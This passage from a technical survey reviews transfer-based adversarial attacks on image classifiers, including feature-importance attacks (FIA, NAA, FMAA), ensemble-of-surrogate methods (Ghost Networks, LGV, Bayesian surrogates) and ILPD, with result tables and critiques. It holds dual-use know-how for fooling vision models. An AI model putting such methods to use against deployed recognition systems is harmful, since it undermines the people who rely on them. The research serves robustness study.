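Wang, Guo and colleagues used 1,000 images from the 2017 competition set, a perturbation budget of 16/255 and ten steps. FIA computed its weights from 30 masked copies of each image. The table gives success rates averaged over the six other undefended models they tested, which were Inception, ResNet and VGG networks. The stronger back-end, PIDIM, combines DIM's random resizing with a patch-wise method that spreads each change over neighbouring pixels.

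| Surrogate | MI-FGSM | PIDIM | FIA | FIA with PIDIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 36.7 | 61.5 | 74.0 | 82.4 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 46.6 | 65.1 | 73.7 | 80.3 |
| ResNet-152 | 64.6 | 85.6 | 87.3 | 91.9 |
| VGG-16 | 84.4 | 91.1 | 96.0 | 97.2 |

FIA beat MI-FGSM by 12 to 37 points, and it beat NRDM and FDA on every surrogate and victim. FIA's gain was larger on surrogates whose ordinary adversarial examples transferred less well.

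These experiments also correct an unequal comparison by Naseer and colleagues, who gave NRDM ten times as many iterations as MI-FGSM. When both attacks ran for ten iterations on VGG-16, NRDM's examples fooled Inception-v3 73.6% of the time and MI-FGSM's did so 80.3% of the time.

FIA also has a hidden advantage because its settings depend on the victim models. Wang, Guo and colleagues masked 30% of pixels when attacking ordinary models and 10% when attacking adversarially trained ones, because each rate worked better on that group. They also shortlisted a few middle layers of each surrogate and chose among them by the results. An attacker who gets no feedback from the victim can't choose the rate or the layer this way, whereas ILA's rule for choosing a layer uses only the surrogate. Avoiding heavy masking matters more than the exact rate. On ordinary victims, rates of 20% and 30% both worked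 well, but 50% destroyed too much of the image and cut success sharply. Using more masked copies of the image helped, but the gain had mostly levelled off by 30 copies.

### NAA: weights from a path integral

*Improving Adversarial Transferability via Neuron Attribution-Based Attacks* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduces the neuron attribution-based attack (NAA), which replaces FIA's masked copies with a more principled measure of importance. A gradient measures only the effect of a small change from a feature's current value. Suppose a feature raises the output steadily until the feature reaches a value of 1, and has no further effect above that. At a value of 4, its gradient is zero, although the network's confidence depends on it. Zhang and colleagues call this saturation and criticize FIA for it. The criticism applies fully to a gradient taken on the clean image, but FIA probably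 avoids some of the problem because its masked copies are already degraded.

To measure a feature's whole contribution, NAA follows the image as it brightens from a black image $x'$ to the original $x$ along the straight line $x_\alpha = x' + \alpha(x - x')$. Let $F$ be the network's output for the true class and $z_j$ the activation of neuron $j$ at the chosen layer. By the chain rule, the output's total rise along the path splits into one term per neuron:

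$$F(x) - F(x') = \sum_j A_j, \qquad A_j = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial z_j} \cdot \frac{dz_j}{d\alpha} \, d\alpha$$

The first factor is how strongly the output responds to the neuron, and the second is how fast the neuron's activation changes. The true class's output is near zero for a black image, so the attributions $A_j$ sum to roughly $F(x)$.

Zhang and colleagues write the second factor as a sum over all pixels, which takes a separate gradient for every neuron, or nearly a million at each point on the path. They avoid this by assuming that the two factors have zero covariance along the path. The average of a product then equals the product of the averages, and the average of the second factor is just the neuron's total change:

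$$A_j \approx (z_j - z_j') \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{m=1}^{n} \frac{\partial F}{\partial z_j}(x_m)$$

This needs only one gradient for each of the $n$ images on the path. The assumption can fail. For example, if the first factor is 0.2 and 0.6 at two points, and the second is 3 and 1, the average of the products is 0.6, but the approximation gives 0.4 × 2 = 0.8. Zhang and colleagues justify the assumption by treating the layers before and after the chosen one as independent, which is doubtful because both factors depend on the same image and the layers were trained together.

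The exact attribution could also be computed with less work, because its second factor, the change in a neuron's activation between neighbouring images on the path, requires only ordinary forward passes. The approximation does provide a convenient loss, a fixed weight times the neuron's current activation.

Zhang and colleagues also tried weighting positive and negative attributions differently and emphasising large or small ones. Treating all of them equally worked best, so an attack that only suppressed features supporting the label would be weaker. With equal treatment, NAA in its main experiments minimises the same kind of sum as FIA, because the black image's activations are constants and drop out of the gradient. NAA differs in averaging the weights over dimmed copies of the image instead of masked ones.

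The next table gives average success rates. Every attack uses Inception-v3 as the surrogate, a perturbation budget of 16/255, ten steps and momentum. The undefended victims are Inception-v4, Inception-ResNet-v2 and a 152-layer ResNet. The other five victims' training included adversarial examples. "Augmented" means the attack is combined with DIM and the patch-wise method.

| Attack | Undefended | Undefended, augmented | Adversarially trained | Adversarially trained, augmented |
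|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 37.9 | 63.7 | 16.6 | 22.3 |
| NRDM | 55.3 | 63.0 | 14.1 | 19.4 |
| FDA | 38.1 | 45.4 | 9.8 | 14.0 |
| FIA | 78.0 | 84.5 | 39.4 | 42.8 |
| NAA | 81.5 | 87.1 | 51.4 | 56.3 |

NAA's success rate is about 3 points higher than FIA's on ordinary victim models and 12 or more points higher on adversarially trained ones. The second figure may somewhat overstate NAA's lead, because Wang, Guo and colleagues measured 43.8% for FIA on the same five victims, though with different images. Against seven other defences, such as image compression and random resizing, the augmented version of NAA averaged 57.9% and that of FIA averaged 52.0%.

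### FMAA and RPA: newer weights and larger masks

FIA and NAA both compute their weights once, on the clean image, and keep them while the image changes. He, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the Transferability via Feature-Momentum Adversarial Attack*, recompute them at every step. Their attack, FMAA, makes new masked copies of the current adversarial image, averages the gradients into $\Delta_t$ as FIA does, and adds the result to a running total:

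$$\beta_{t+1} = \lambda \beta_t + \frac{\Delta_t}{\|\Delta_t\|_1}$$

This is the momentum formula of MI-FGSM applied to the feature weights. The pixel updates have their own momentum as well.

With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, a budget of 16/255 and ten steps, FMAA had an average attack success rate of 84.5% on eight undefended victim models, compared with 74.5% for FIA and 37.3% for MI-FGSM. In the published averages, which are slightly higher because they include the surrogate, FMAA outperformed FIA by 10.0 points with Inception-ResNet-v2 as the surrogate, 4.2 with ResNet-152 and 1.7 with VGG-16, where FIA's already high success rate left little room for improvement.

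He and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 1.1, which is surprising for a method built on keeping the weights current, because old gradients then grow instead of fading. By the tenth step, the gradient from the clean image counts about 2.4 times as much as the newest one. The attack transferred best with $\lambda$ between 1.0 and 1.5, and less well with $\lambda = 0$, which uses only the newest gradient. FMAA's gain therefore comes from correcting FIA's original weights gradually rather than discarding them at each step.

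FMAA also uses more computation in this comparison. FIA averages 30 gradients once, while FMAA averages 30 at each of ten steps, for a total of 300. He et al. didn't report results for FIA with 300 masked copies, though the tests in the FIA paper suggest that the extra copies would add little.

A larger problem is that FIA's measured success rate varies a lot between papers. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, Wang, Guo and colleagues measured an average of 60.0% on five adversarially trained victims, while He and colleagues measured 75.0%. Both groups used the 2017 competition images, a perturbation limit of 16/255 and ten steps. FMAA beat FIA on those victims by 4.4 points, less than a third of the 15-point gap between the two papers.

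The Random Patch Attack (RPA), introduced in *Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Random Patch* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2022), changes FIA's masks by applying random transformations to patches of the image instead of dropping single pixels. A patch can cover a whole local pattern, most of which would stay visible if only single pixels were missing. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024) extends patch-wise masks to targeted attacks. It starts from an existing adversarial image, computes one set of averaged weights for the target class and another for the original class, and combines them to push the features towards the target class and away from the original. It also smooths the weights across neighbouring positions, since the regions a convolutional network relies on tend to cluster.

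### BFA and P2FA: leaving the single direction

*Improving the transferability of adversarial examples through black-box feature attacks* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced BFA, which, as the title indicates, targets features in models that the attacker can't inspect. Three of the paper's four authors then worked on the Pixel2Feature Attack (P2FA), which is based on an explanation of why feature-level attacks stop improving.

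*Pixel2Feature Attack (P2FA)* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) argues that existing feature-level attacks take many steps in pixel space but amount to a single step in feature space, along the direction of feature importance. This is true of FIA because its loss is linear in the features, so its gradient with respect to them is always $\Delta$. If an attacker could move the features directly, $T$ steps of size $\eta$ would take them from $z_0$ to $z_0 - T\eta\Delta$, the same point that one step of size $T\eta$ would reach.

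P2FA perturbs the features several times, guided by their importance, and then inverts the result to obtain an image. Several steps differ from one long step only if the direction changes between them. For example, suppose two features have values 4 and 2.5, and the class score is the larger value. Only the first feature affects the score at the start, so four unit steps with fixed weights lower it to 0 and leave the second untouched, giving a score of 2.5. If the attack recomputes the weights after each step, it lowers the first feature twice, the second once and the first again, ending at (1, 1.5) with a score of 1.5. The total change is the same size, but the attack no longer lowers a feature after it has stopped affecting the score.

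Inversion is the hard part, because there may be no image within the pixel budget whose features $g(x^{adv})$ are close to the features $z^*$ that the attacker reached. If the attacker searches for one by reducing the squared distance to $z^*$, the gradient at the clean image is proportional to $J^\top(z^* - z_0)$, the same as ILA's with $z^* - z_0$ as the guide. The many feature steps then serve to find a better guide, and how much they help against the victim model depends on how closely an image within the budget can match $z^*$.

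The claim that earlier attacks take only one feature step describes the FIA and NAA losses well, but not the path the features follow. The attacker can change the features only through the pixels, and each pixel's effect on them shifts as the image changes, so the features don't move in a straight line. The claim fits FMAA less well because its weights change. FMAA's results partly support the view that taking only one feature step is a weakness. Updating the weights helped, but using only the latest weights helped less than also keeping the old ones.

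Liu and colleagues report that P2FA transfers better than the previous best attacks. The 2026 benchmark ranks P2FA and BFA against their predecessors in the same setting.

### Does the masking itself supply the gain?

Input augmentation averages out surrogate-specific detail without identifying important features. If the masks in FIA have the same effect, an attacker could apply them with the ordinary classification loss instead of targeting inner-layer features.

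Written out for one step, the two procedures are very similar. Let $v(\cdot)$ be the gradient of the true class's score with respect to the features, $M_n$ the masks, and $J(\cdot)$ the matrix of derivatives of the features with respect to the pixels. Up to scale, FIA uses the first of these pixel gradients, and masking as plain augmentation would use the second:

$$J(x_t)^\top \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n} v(x \odot M_n) \qquad\qquad \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n} M_n \odot J(x_t \odot M_n)^\top v(x_t \odot M_n)$$

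In FIA, the layers below the chosen one process the unmasked image, and the average comes from the clean image $x$ instead of the current image $x_t$. FMAA uses $x_t$, as MI-FGSM does, so a direct test would compare FMAA with MI-FGSM run on 30 masked copies per step, which takes about the same compute. Neither the FIA nor the FMAA experiments include this comparison, so the evidence is indirect.

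Wang, Guo and colleagues compared three losses at the same layer: unweighted distortion, distortion weighted by the clean image's gradient, and distortion weighted by a gradient averaged over masked copies. The third performed best by a large margin in every case, which establishes that averaging matters a great deal within a feature-level attack. But the comparison doesn't show whether averaging isolates object features or only reduces noise, because the second loss depends throughout on one noisy gradient and would do badly either way. Their evidence for the object-feature explanation is visual. In VGG-16, maps of the averaged gradient look cleaner and concentrate more on the object than maps of the raw gradient.

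NAA beats FIA without using masks, so masks in particular are not essential. However, its dimmed copies are much the same augmentation that SIM uses with the classification loss. Zhang and colleagues also say that their implementation follows SmoothGrad, an older technique that averages gradients over copies with random noise added. NAA's advantage may therefore come as much from the choice of copies as from the path integral.

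FIA adds less on normally trained target models once augmentation is present, as expected if the two partly fix the same problem. With Inception-v3 as the source model, its lead over MI-FGSM shrinks from 37 points to 21 when both are combined with PIDIM. With ResNet-152, the lead shrinks from 23 points to 6, and PIDIM without any feature loss comes within 2 points of plain FIA. The NAA experiments show a similar drop for Inception-v3, from 40 points to 21. Augmentation could therefore have provided about half of FIA's original gain from Inception-v3.

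The other half is harder to explain away. In the NAA experiments, augmentation only reduced FIA's lead on adversarially trained victims from 22.9 to 20.5 points. Variance tuning, which averages gradients under the classification loss, didn't match FIA either. In the experiments of He and colleagues, it averaged 58.9% from Inception-v3, compared with FIA's 74.5%, despite using more gradients. But variance tuning is a weak substitute for masking, since it also did worse than the random-noise baseline of Li and colleagues.

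All three groups that varied the layer also found that middle layers transfer best. In NAA's tests on Inception-v3, attacking deep layers gave the highest success on the surrogate, while attacking middle layers gave the highest success on other models. Masking under the classification loss involves no choice of layer, so this pattern suggests that the choice of layer has its own effect on transfer, separate from that of masking. The 2023 benchmark runs FIA and NAA with a stronger back-end than any of these experiments used.

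## Many models from one: Ghost Networks, LGV and Bayesian surrogates

FIA and its successors average gradients over altered copies of the image. An attacker can also average over altered copies of the surrogate, all derived from a single trained network. The attack then tries to raise the average loss over $K$ sets of weights, and the methods differ mainly in how they obtain those weights. Ghost Networks randomly alter the trained network without further training. LGV and the Bayesian method train it for about ten more epochs (passes through the training images).

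Computing this average exactly takes $K$ gradients per step. An attack can instead approximate it by using a different version of the network at each step, which takes only one gradient each time, the same as I-FGSM.

The two procedures aren't quite equivalent, because I-FGSM keeps only the sign of each gradient. Suppose one pixel's gradients across four versions are 0.4, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5, while another's are 2, −0.5, −0.5 and 1. Both average 0.5, so an attack that uses the average gradient moves both pixels the same way. If the attack uses one version per step, the first pixel moves four steps in one direction, while the second moves two steps each way and ends where it began. Using one version per step therefore mostly changes pixels on which the versions agree.

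### Ghost Networks

Li, Bai and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Transferable Adversarial Examples via Ghost Networks*, make new versions by disturbing the signals inside the network. In Inception-v3 and Inception-v4, they apply dropout throughout the network:

$$x_{l+1} = f_l\left(\frac{r_l * x_l}{1-\Lambda}\right)$$

Here $x_l$ holds the activations entering layer $l$, and $r_l$ is a random mask that sets each one to zero with probability $\Lambda$. The division keeps the expected input unchanged. Developers normally use dropout only during training, and in only a few layers. Li, Bai and colleagues found in preliminary tests that switching on a network's existing dropout layers didn't improve transfer.

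Residual networks are built from blocks that each add their output $F_l(x_l)$ to an unchanged copy of their input, carried by a "skip connection". For these networks, the attack multiplies the copy by a random factor:

$$x_{l+1} = \lambda_l x_l + F_l(x_l), \qquad \lambda_l \sim U[1-\Lambda,\, 1+\Lambda]$$

This in effect varies a weight that is normally fixed at 1. The factors multiply from block to block, so ten consecutive factors of 1.1 enlarge an early signal 2.6 times. Deeper networks therefore tolerate less disturbance. Li, Bai and colleagues chose $\Lambda$ so that accuracy dropped by about 10%, which gave 0.22 for ResNet-50 and 0.12 for ResNet-152. For Inception-v3, dropping 0.6% of activations was enough.

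Their experiments used a budget of 8/255, ten steps, and 5,000 ImageNet images that all nine test models classified correctly. The table gives average success rates on the eight models other than the surrogate, three of which were adversarially trained.

| Networks attacked | Gradients per step | ResNet-50, I-FGSM | ResNet-50, MI-FGSM | Inception-v3, I-FGSM | Inception-v3, MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
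| The original | 1 | 16.3 | 29.4 | 5.3 | 13.7 |
| One ghost, kept throughout | 1 | 8.4 | 17.4 | 1.7 | 5.6 |
| A new ghost at each step | 1 | 23.4 | 39.4 | 6.3 | 17.6 |
| The same ten ghosts at each step | 10 | 28.8 | 44.5 | 6.3 | 17.9 |
| Ten new ghosts at each step | 10 | 35.9 | 50.6 | 12.3 | 28.3 |

A single ghost is a much worse surrogate than the original network, so the gain comes entirely from using many of them. For all six surrogates that Li, Bai and colleagues tried, using a new ghost at each step helped MI-FGSM more than I-FGSM. The momentum in MI-FGSM sums gradients from several ghosts, which probably brings the attack closer to a true average.

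Li, Bai and colleagues also found that the outputs of ghost networks differ from one another at least as much as those of separately trained networks, but each ghost helps the attack less than a trained network does. With I-FGSM, three fixed ghosts of one ResNet-50 averaged 28.9% over all nine models (including the surrogate), while three separately trained ResNet-50s averaged 33.6%. Ghosts need no extra training, though, and using thirty ghosts of one network raised the average to 38.3% with the same three gradients per step.

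### LGV: saving weights along a training run

In *LGV*, Gubri, Cordy and colleagues (2022) started with an even simpler change to the model, adding fresh Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.005 to all 25.6 million weights of a ResNet-50 at each step of I-FGSM. This improved transfer to all eight victim models. Adding noise to the pixel gradient instead didn't help at any strength they tried.

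A small change $e$ to the weights changes the pixel gradient by about $J_w e$, where $J_w$ is the matrix of derivatives of the pixel gradient with respect to the weights. Weight noise therefore mostly disturbs the pixels whose gradients depend most on the exact weights, which are the ones an attacker would want to stop relying on. Noise added directly to the gradient, by contrast, disturbs every pixel equally.

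LGV, short for "large geometric vicinity", replaces the noise with weights from an actual training run.

1. Take a trained network and continue training it with a constant, high learning rate. Gubri and colleagues used 0.05, half the rate at which the original training began.
2. Save the weights four times per epoch for ten epochs, which gives 40 sets $w_1, \dots, w_{40}$.
3. Shuffle the sets and run I-FGSM, computing each gradient on the next set and starting again when they run out:

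$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\{x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(f_{w_t}(x_t), y))\}$$

The extra training takes less than a tenth as long as the original 130 epochs, and five epochs work nearly as well against most victims. Each attack step still needs only one gradient. Learning rates from 0.01 to 0.1 worked well, but at a rate of 1 training became chaotic and success against a ResNet-50 victim fell from 95% to 9%. At 0.05, the training loss initially jumped from 0.95 to 3.1, which Gubri and colleagues take as a sign that the network had left its original minimum. The 40 networks combined are a better surrogate than the original network but a less accurate classifier, with 70.8% accuracy on clean images compared with 76.1%.

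The main experiments ran attacks for 50 steps on 2,000 ImageNet images, with a perturbation budget of 4/255. The ResNet-50 victim in the table is a separately trained network, and the last column gives the average over all eight victims.

| Attack from ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-201 | Inception-v3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 45.3 | 17.5 | 5.3 | 23.1 |
| I-FGSM with weight noise | 60.6 | 22.9 | 6.6 | 31.4 |
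| Ghost Networks | 63.9 | 24.8 | 6.8 | 33.6 |
| I-FGSM with DIM and momentum | 81.2 | 49.3 | 19.4 | 53.7 |
| LGV | 95.4 | 69.3 | 25.3 | 70.9 |
| LGV with DIM and momentum | 96.9 | 82.3 | 45.4 | 81.6 |

Ghost Networks beat plain weight noise by only 0.2 to 3.4 points, depending on the victim. Combining them with LGV lowered LGV's success on every victim. Gubri and colleagues conclude that dropout and scaled skip connections are poor substitutes for moving through weight space, which LGV does directly.

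DIM's random resizing seems to help in a different way from LGV, since LGV with DIM and momentum gained 20 points on Inception-v3. But the benefits overlap, because LGV's average lead over the original network shrinks from 48 points to 28 when both use DIM and momentum.

### The explanation from flat regions

Gubri and colleagues explain LGV's success by the shape of the loss in weight space. A network is in a flat region if small changes to its weights barely change its loss. Researchers studying ordinary accuracy have long been interested in flatness because the loss surface for new data is somewhat shifted from the one for training data, and a shift raises the loss only slightly if the network is in a wide, flat region of low loss.

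They suggest that surrogate and victim are misaligned in a similar way. The victim's loss, as a function of the image, resembles the surrogate's, but its peaks are in slightly different places. Suppose the surrogate has a narrow peak where the loss is $10 - 4|u|$ at a distance $u$ from the top, and a broad one where it is $7 - 0.5|u|$. An attack on the surrogate will tend toward the narrow peak, where the loss is higher. If the victim's peaks are shifted by 2, the images at the tops of the surrogate's narrow and broad peaks have losses of 2 and 6 on the victim, so the broad peak transfers better. According to this hypothesis, surrogates from flat regions of weight space have broader peaks.

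Gubri and colleagues tested the first part of this by measuring flatness at the original network, at individual LGV networks, and at a network whose weights are the mean of all 40 sets. The curvature measures in the table come from the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the weights. The fourth column gives the rise in loss after moving the weights a distance of 100 in random directions.

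| Network | Largest curvature | Total curvature | Rise in loss | Average transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 558 | 16,258 | 6.67 | 23.1 |
| Individual LGV networks | 168 | 4,295 | 1.12 | Generally below the original |
| Mean of the LGV weights | 30 | 1,837 | 0.40 | 50.3 |

The mean is the flattest of the three and transfers best, as predicted. Gubri and colleagues also plotted the loss over planes in image space, each containing a clean image and two adversarial versions of it. LGV's examples lay on broad peaks and the original network's on sharp ones. The loss surface of the ResNet-50 victim looked like a shifted version of LGV's.

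Each individual LGV network is flatter than the original by every measure, yet is generally a worse surrogate. Gubri and colleagues acknowledge that something besides flatness must be involved, and they looked for it in the directions in which the 40 sets of weights differ from their mean. Their controls start from either the original weights or the LGV mean and add different random noise at each step.

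| Starting weights | Change added at each step | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 23.1 |
| Original | Random noise | 31.4 |
| Original | Half-size deviations from another network's LGV run | 40.7 |
| LGV mean | None | 50.3 |
| LGV mean | Random noise | 55.8 |
| LGV mean | Deviations from another network's LGV run | 64.6 |
| LGV mean | Random mixtures of its own deviations | 70.0 |
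| LGV mean | Its own deviations, which is LGV | 70.9 |

Moving to the mean of LGV's saved weights accounts for 27 points of its 48-point gain. Random noise around the mean adds 5 or 6, and replacing the noise with LGV's own deviations from the mean adds another 15. The exact saved weights hardly matter, since random mixtures of the deviations do almost as well. The mean is a flatter starting point, but flatness explains at most a little over half of the gain, and it may explain less because the extra training also changed other things.

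Deviations from another network's run also help, which is surprising. Two separately trained networks have no obvious reason to use the same weight for the same purpose, so a direction that helps one should do little for the other. The borrowed deviations might help just because they have about the right size in each layer. Training moves some layers much more than others, whereas the random noise has the same size for every weight. Adding noise scaled to match the size of LGV's deviations in each layer would test this.

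The deviations had to be halved when added to an original network. Success was 33 points lower on average at full size than at half size. This supports the flatness account, because an attacker can move further from a flat point before the network stops working.

### Bayesian surrogates

Ordinary training produces one set of weights. Bayesian learning instead aims for a probability distribution over all sets of weights that are plausible given the training data $D$, called the posterior $p(w|D)$. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Making Substitute Models More Bayesian Can Enhance Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, attack networks drawn from an approximate posterior:

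$$\max_{x^{adv}} \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathcal{L}(f_{w_i}(x^{adv}), y), \qquad w_i \sim p(w|D)$$

The attacker draws new networks at each step, so the attack can use any number of them. Each step computes $M$ gradients, so with $M = 1$ it takes the same amount of computation as a step of I-FGSM or LGV. The paper doesn't state $M$ for its main comparison, which makes its gains hard to judge at equal computation.

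Li, Guo and colleagues present this as a way to minimise the average probability that the posterior gives to the true label. That goal can differ from maximising the average loss. If two sampled networks give the true label probabilities of 0.01 and 0.9, both the average loss and the average probability are higher than if both networks give 0.4. An attack that maximises the average loss can therefore keep raising the loss on networks it has already fooled.

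The simplest posterior they try is a Gaussian centred on the trained weights, with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ for every weight. Without further training, this is the same idea as the weight noise of Gubri and colleagues. But noise can turn a good network into a bad one, so Li, Guo and colleagues fine-tune the centre $\hat{w}$ to keep the networks around it accurate. Averaging the training loss over many noisy networks would be expensive, so they minimise the worst loss within a distance $\lambda$:

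$$\min_{\hat{w}} \max_{\|\Delta\| \le \lambda} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}(f_{\hat{w}+\Delta}(x_i), y_i)$$

To a first approximation, the worst $\Delta$ points along the gradient $g$ of the training loss, so $\Delta^* = \lambda g / \|g\|$. Each update needs two gradients, one at $\hat{w}$ and one a short way along $\Delta^*$. This objective has the same form as sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) describes as the most popular way to find flat minima. The Bayesian method trains for flatness directly, whereas LGV reaches a flatter region as a side effect of its high learning rate.

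The full method also learns the shape of the posterior using SWAG, a technique that records the weights during fine-tuning and computes their mean and variance. The attacker then draws from

$$w \sim \mathcal{N}(w_{SWA},\ \Sigma_{SWAG} + \sigma^2 I)$$

Li, Guo and colleagues kept only a separate variance for each weight, because including correlations between weights made little difference. This fits the suggestion that LGV's borrowed deviations help mostly because of their size in each part of the network.

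The next table shows the effect of adding the ingredients one at a time, using I-FGSM. The CIFAR-10 column gives the average over six victim models, with ResNet-18 as the surrogate and a budget of 4/255. The other two columns use ImageNet, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a budget of 8/255.

| Surrogate | CIFAR-10 average | VGG-19 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 43.1 | 39.2 | 15.6 |
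| Gaussian noise, no fine-tuning | 57.4 | 66.7 | 31.0 |
| Gaussian noise, fine-tuned | 79.0 | 93.5 | 51.0 |
| Fine-tuned, with SWAG | 83.4 | 97.7 | 73.2 |

The last step, adding SWAG, gains 22 points on Inception-v3, but part of that gain may come from a higher learning rate. Fine-tuning used a rate of 0.05 with SWAG and 0.001 without it. LGV relies mainly on the same high rate, 0.05, and also trains for ten epochs. The full Bayesian method can reasonably be seen as LGV with a sharpness-aware training loss and Gaussian sampling in place of saved weights. It needs about twice as much extra training computation as LGV because each update takes two gradients.

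In the main ImageNet comparison, every method used ResNet-50 as the surrogate, I-FGSM as the back-end and a budget of 8/255. The I-FGSM baseline ran for 50 steps. The first column of results is the average over ten convolutional victims, and ViT-B is a vision transformer.

| Attack | Average of ten | Inception-v3 | ViT-B | Adversarially trained ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 27.7 | 15.6 | 4.7 | 9.3 |
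| ILA++ | 62.9 | 41.6 | 9.5 | 10.1 |
| LGV | 72.3 | 45.8 | 11.2 | 10.6 |
| Bayesian method | 91.3 | 73.1 | 21.7 | 11.0 |

The Bayesian method beats LGV by 19 points on average. Sampling from a Gaussian probably isn't the reason, because random mixtures of LGV's deviations did no better than its saved weights. The sharpness-aware fine-tuning is a likelier cause. Li, Guo and colleagues varied the distance $\lambda$ from 0 to 2, where 0 removes the sharpness-aware part of the training. Average success on the same ten victims rose with $\lambda$, then dropped drastically once $\lambda$ was too large. None of the methods did much against the adversarially trained ResNet-50.

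The size of the lead is uncertain for another reason. In a separate test with a budget of 4/255, again with 50 steps, the Bayesian method fooled a ResNeXt-50 victim 77.9% of the time. Gubri and colleagues had reported 83.7% for LGV against a ResNeXt-50 with the same budget, number of steps and step size. That result is hard to reconcile with a 19-point deficit for LGV, though it doesn't show that LGV is better, because the images and the initial surrogate weights may have differed.

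Feature-level attacks also add less when the surrogate is better. ILA++ raised success on Inception-v3 by 26 points with the original ResNet-50 as the surrogate and by 14.5 points with the Bayesian one. Averaged over ten victims, the gains were 35 and 3 points, though the second is small partly because success was already above 90%. All of these comparisons used plain I-FGSM as the base attack, which the 2023 benchmark replaced with a stronger back-end. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples via Bayesian Attacks* (2023), a follow-up, randomises the input as well as the weights.

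### Flatness around the image

Flat weights can help an attack only through their effect on the loss around the adversarial image. There is a simple link between the two in a network's first layer. If that layer computes $Wx$, changing the image by $\delta$ has the same effect on that image as changing the weights by $\Delta W = W\delta x^\top / \|x\|^2$, because

$$(W + \Delta W)x = Wx + W\delta = W(x + \delta)$$

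So if the loss on an image barely changes under any small change to the weights, it also barely changes under any small change to the image. *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* develops a similar link between input space and weight space, but uses it to explain why data augmentation makes models more robust, not why attacks transfer. The argument is also incomplete for LGV, because Gubri and colleagues measured the flatness of the weights on training images, where the loss is low, while an attack needs flatness at an adversarial image, where the loss is high.

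Several later papers study flatness around the image directly. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Low-Cost Optimization via Maximin Expected Flatness* (2024) found that flatter adversarial examples transferred better, but noted that the theory behind this was still underexplored. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) supplies some of that theory. It relates transfer to flatness around the adversarial example and to how far the surrogates differ from the victim, so flatness helps if that difference is limited.

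This could explain the results for the individual LGV networks. The high learning rate made each network flatter, but it may also have made it behave less like an ordinary victim model. Combining many of the networks may undo some of that difference. The individual networks' lower accuracy makes this explanation plausible, but it isn't direct evidence.

The same paper's attack uses several surrogates and searches for the worst nearby point separately for each. It transferred better than two versions that used a single worst point for all surrogates. A shared point can miss the direction in which an individual surrogate's loss is steep, leaving the example in a region where the loss is flat on average but sharp for some surrogates.

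*Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) argues that an example can look flat by one measure, such as having similar loss values around it, and still overfit the surrogate. It proposes combining the loss values near the example with how much the gradient changes there. These two measures can disagree when the loss has small ripples. If the loss along some direction is $5 + 0.1\sin(100u)$, it never varies by more than 0.2, but its slope swings between −10 and 10. The loss surfaces that Gubri and colleagues plotted are averaged over 500 images, which would hide ripples that differ from image to image.

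## Changing features and weights during the attack: ILPD, Clean Feature Mixup, AWT and CORTA

LGV and the Bayesian method alter their surrogates before the attack begins. Other methods alter the surrogate at each gradient step, based on the current adversarial image. ILPD, DHF and Clean Feature Mixup blend clean features into the adversarial ones, AWT adjusts the surrogate's weights, and CORTA changes both features and weights. None of these methods needs a training run first, so an attacker can apply them to a downloaded network without its training data.

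### ILPD: the gradient at a weakened example

Li and colleagues proposed intermediate-level perturbation decay (ILPD) in their 2023 paper on how ILA strays from its guide. A longer feature change exactly along the guide may be out of reach within the pixel budget, so ILPD works backwards. It shrinks the current feature change by a factor $\gamma$ and looks for an image for which even the shrunken change raises the loss:

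$$\max_{x^{adv}} \mathcal{L}\left(h\left(\tfrac{1}{\gamma}\, g(x^{adv}) + \left(1-\tfrac{1}{\gamma}\right) g(x)\right), y\right)$$

If the shrunken change is the guide, the actual change has the same direction and is $\gamma$ times as long. Setting $\gamma = 1$ gives the ordinary attack. The best value on ImageNet was $\gamma = 10$, which makes the mixture 90% clean.

Suppose one feature change raises the surrogate's loss by 6 at full size but by nothing at a tenth of its size, because it must cover most of the distance before reaching a small region where the surrogate errs. Another raises the loss by 5 at full size and by 0.5 at a tenth. I-FGSM would produce the first change and ILPD the second. ILPD relies on the loss continuing to rise as the change grows to full size. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the later layers are non-linear, so this isn't guaranteed, especially when $\gamma$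 is far above 10.

The effect on the gradient is simple. Let $u(z)$ be the gradient of the classification loss with respect to the features, computed at features $z$, and let $J(x_t)$ again be the derivatives of the features with respect to the pixels. I-FGSM and ILPD then use these pixel gradients:

$$J(x_t)^\top u(g(x_t)) \qquad\qquad \frac{1}{\gamma} J(x_t)^\top u\left(\tfrac{1}{\gamma}\, g(x_t) + \left(1-\tfrac{1}{\gamma}\right) g(x)\right)$$

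The leading factor $1/\gamma$ has no effect, because the attack uses only the sign of the gradient. The layers below the mixing point still process the real adversarial image, while the layers above it compute their gradient for a much weaker adversarial image.

This helps because an adversarial image nearly always fools the surrogate more strongly than the victim. For the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient with respect to the class scores is the vector of predicted probabilities minus a vector with 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere. Suppose there are three classes, the first is the true one, and the surrogate already gives them probabilities of 0.01, 0.97 and 0.02. Its gradient is (−0.99, 0.97, 0.02), so following it mainly pushes the image deeper into the second class. A victim with probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 has a gradient of (−0.4, 0.2, 0.2), and the cosine similarity between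 the two gradients is 0.87. If mixing in clean features returns the surrogate to probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the cosine similarity rises to 0.99.

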